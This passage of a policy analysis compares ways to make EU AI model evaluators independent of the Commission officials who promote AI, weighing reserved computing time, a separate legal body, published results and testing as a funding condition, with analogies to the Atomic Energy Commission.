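| Design | What it fixes | Approximate cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing time | Evaluators no longer have to ask a promoter for chips | €3.5 million a year for 200 chips | The Commission still controls the evaluators' budget |
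| Separate legal body | Promoters no longer control evaluators' budgets and careers | Tens of millions of euros a year, and a new law | Political pressure and scarce staff |
| Published results | Officials can't quietly ignore a bad result | Little money, some risk to secrets | Publication alone doesn't stop a release |
| Testing as a funding condition | Publicly supported models get tested before release | About €36,000 of computing for a long hacking test, plus delay | Privately funded models |

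Reserved computing time would be the quickest option to arrange. The evaluator would have to control the chips itself and decide which models run on them and when, because otherwise it would have to bargain with EuroHPC whenever the machine was busy. The evaluator could lend unused hours to researchers and take them back at short notice.

A separate legal body would go much further. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several authors who want a single external body with a clear mandate for tasks such as auditing AI or responding to incidents. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the European Parliament's lead negotiators proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff. DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed the idea on behalf of small technology companies, which suggests that independence can appeal to businesses too. The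 Commission kept the office inside its own administration. Reversing that now would mean amending the AI Act, which gives the Commission the enforcement powers, and the new body might need years to hire staff.

The Commission could make a smaller change on its own. It created the AI Office by a decision that it can revise, so it could move the enforcement units to another directorate-general and leave promotion where it is. The Interior Department separates offshore revenue in a similar way, by placing it under a different assistant secretary. After the move, evaluators would no longer share a director-general with the people who promote AI, although both groups would still answer to the same Commission president.

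Congress tried publication as a reform in 1957, after learning of the advisers' doubts about the Lake Erie reactor only because an AEC commissioner mentioned them at a hearing. The European Commission could publish the Scientific Panel's alerts about dangerous models, with its response to each. It would have to remove commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. Officials would at least have to give reasons for rejecting a warning. But the AEC's history suggests that publication alone is not enough, because the body promoting the technology still makes the decision.

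Funding conditions could apply affirmative safety, a principle some researchers want to borrow from nuclear regulation, under which a developer must show that certain risks are below a fixed limit before it proceeds. In 1956 the AEC instead approved construction first and asked for the proof later. EuroHPC could require the proof, judged by an outside evaluator, before EUROPA releases its weights. One long hacking test would use about 0.1% of the computing needed to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The delay would burden the consortium more than the computing would.

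Developers would be more likely to accept the condition before they received their GPU-hours than after. When the EU decides on up to €4 billion for expanding the Gigafactories, it will have the kind of leverage over them that reactor insurance gave Congress in 1957. It could make part of that money conditional on each site reserving computing time for evaluators.
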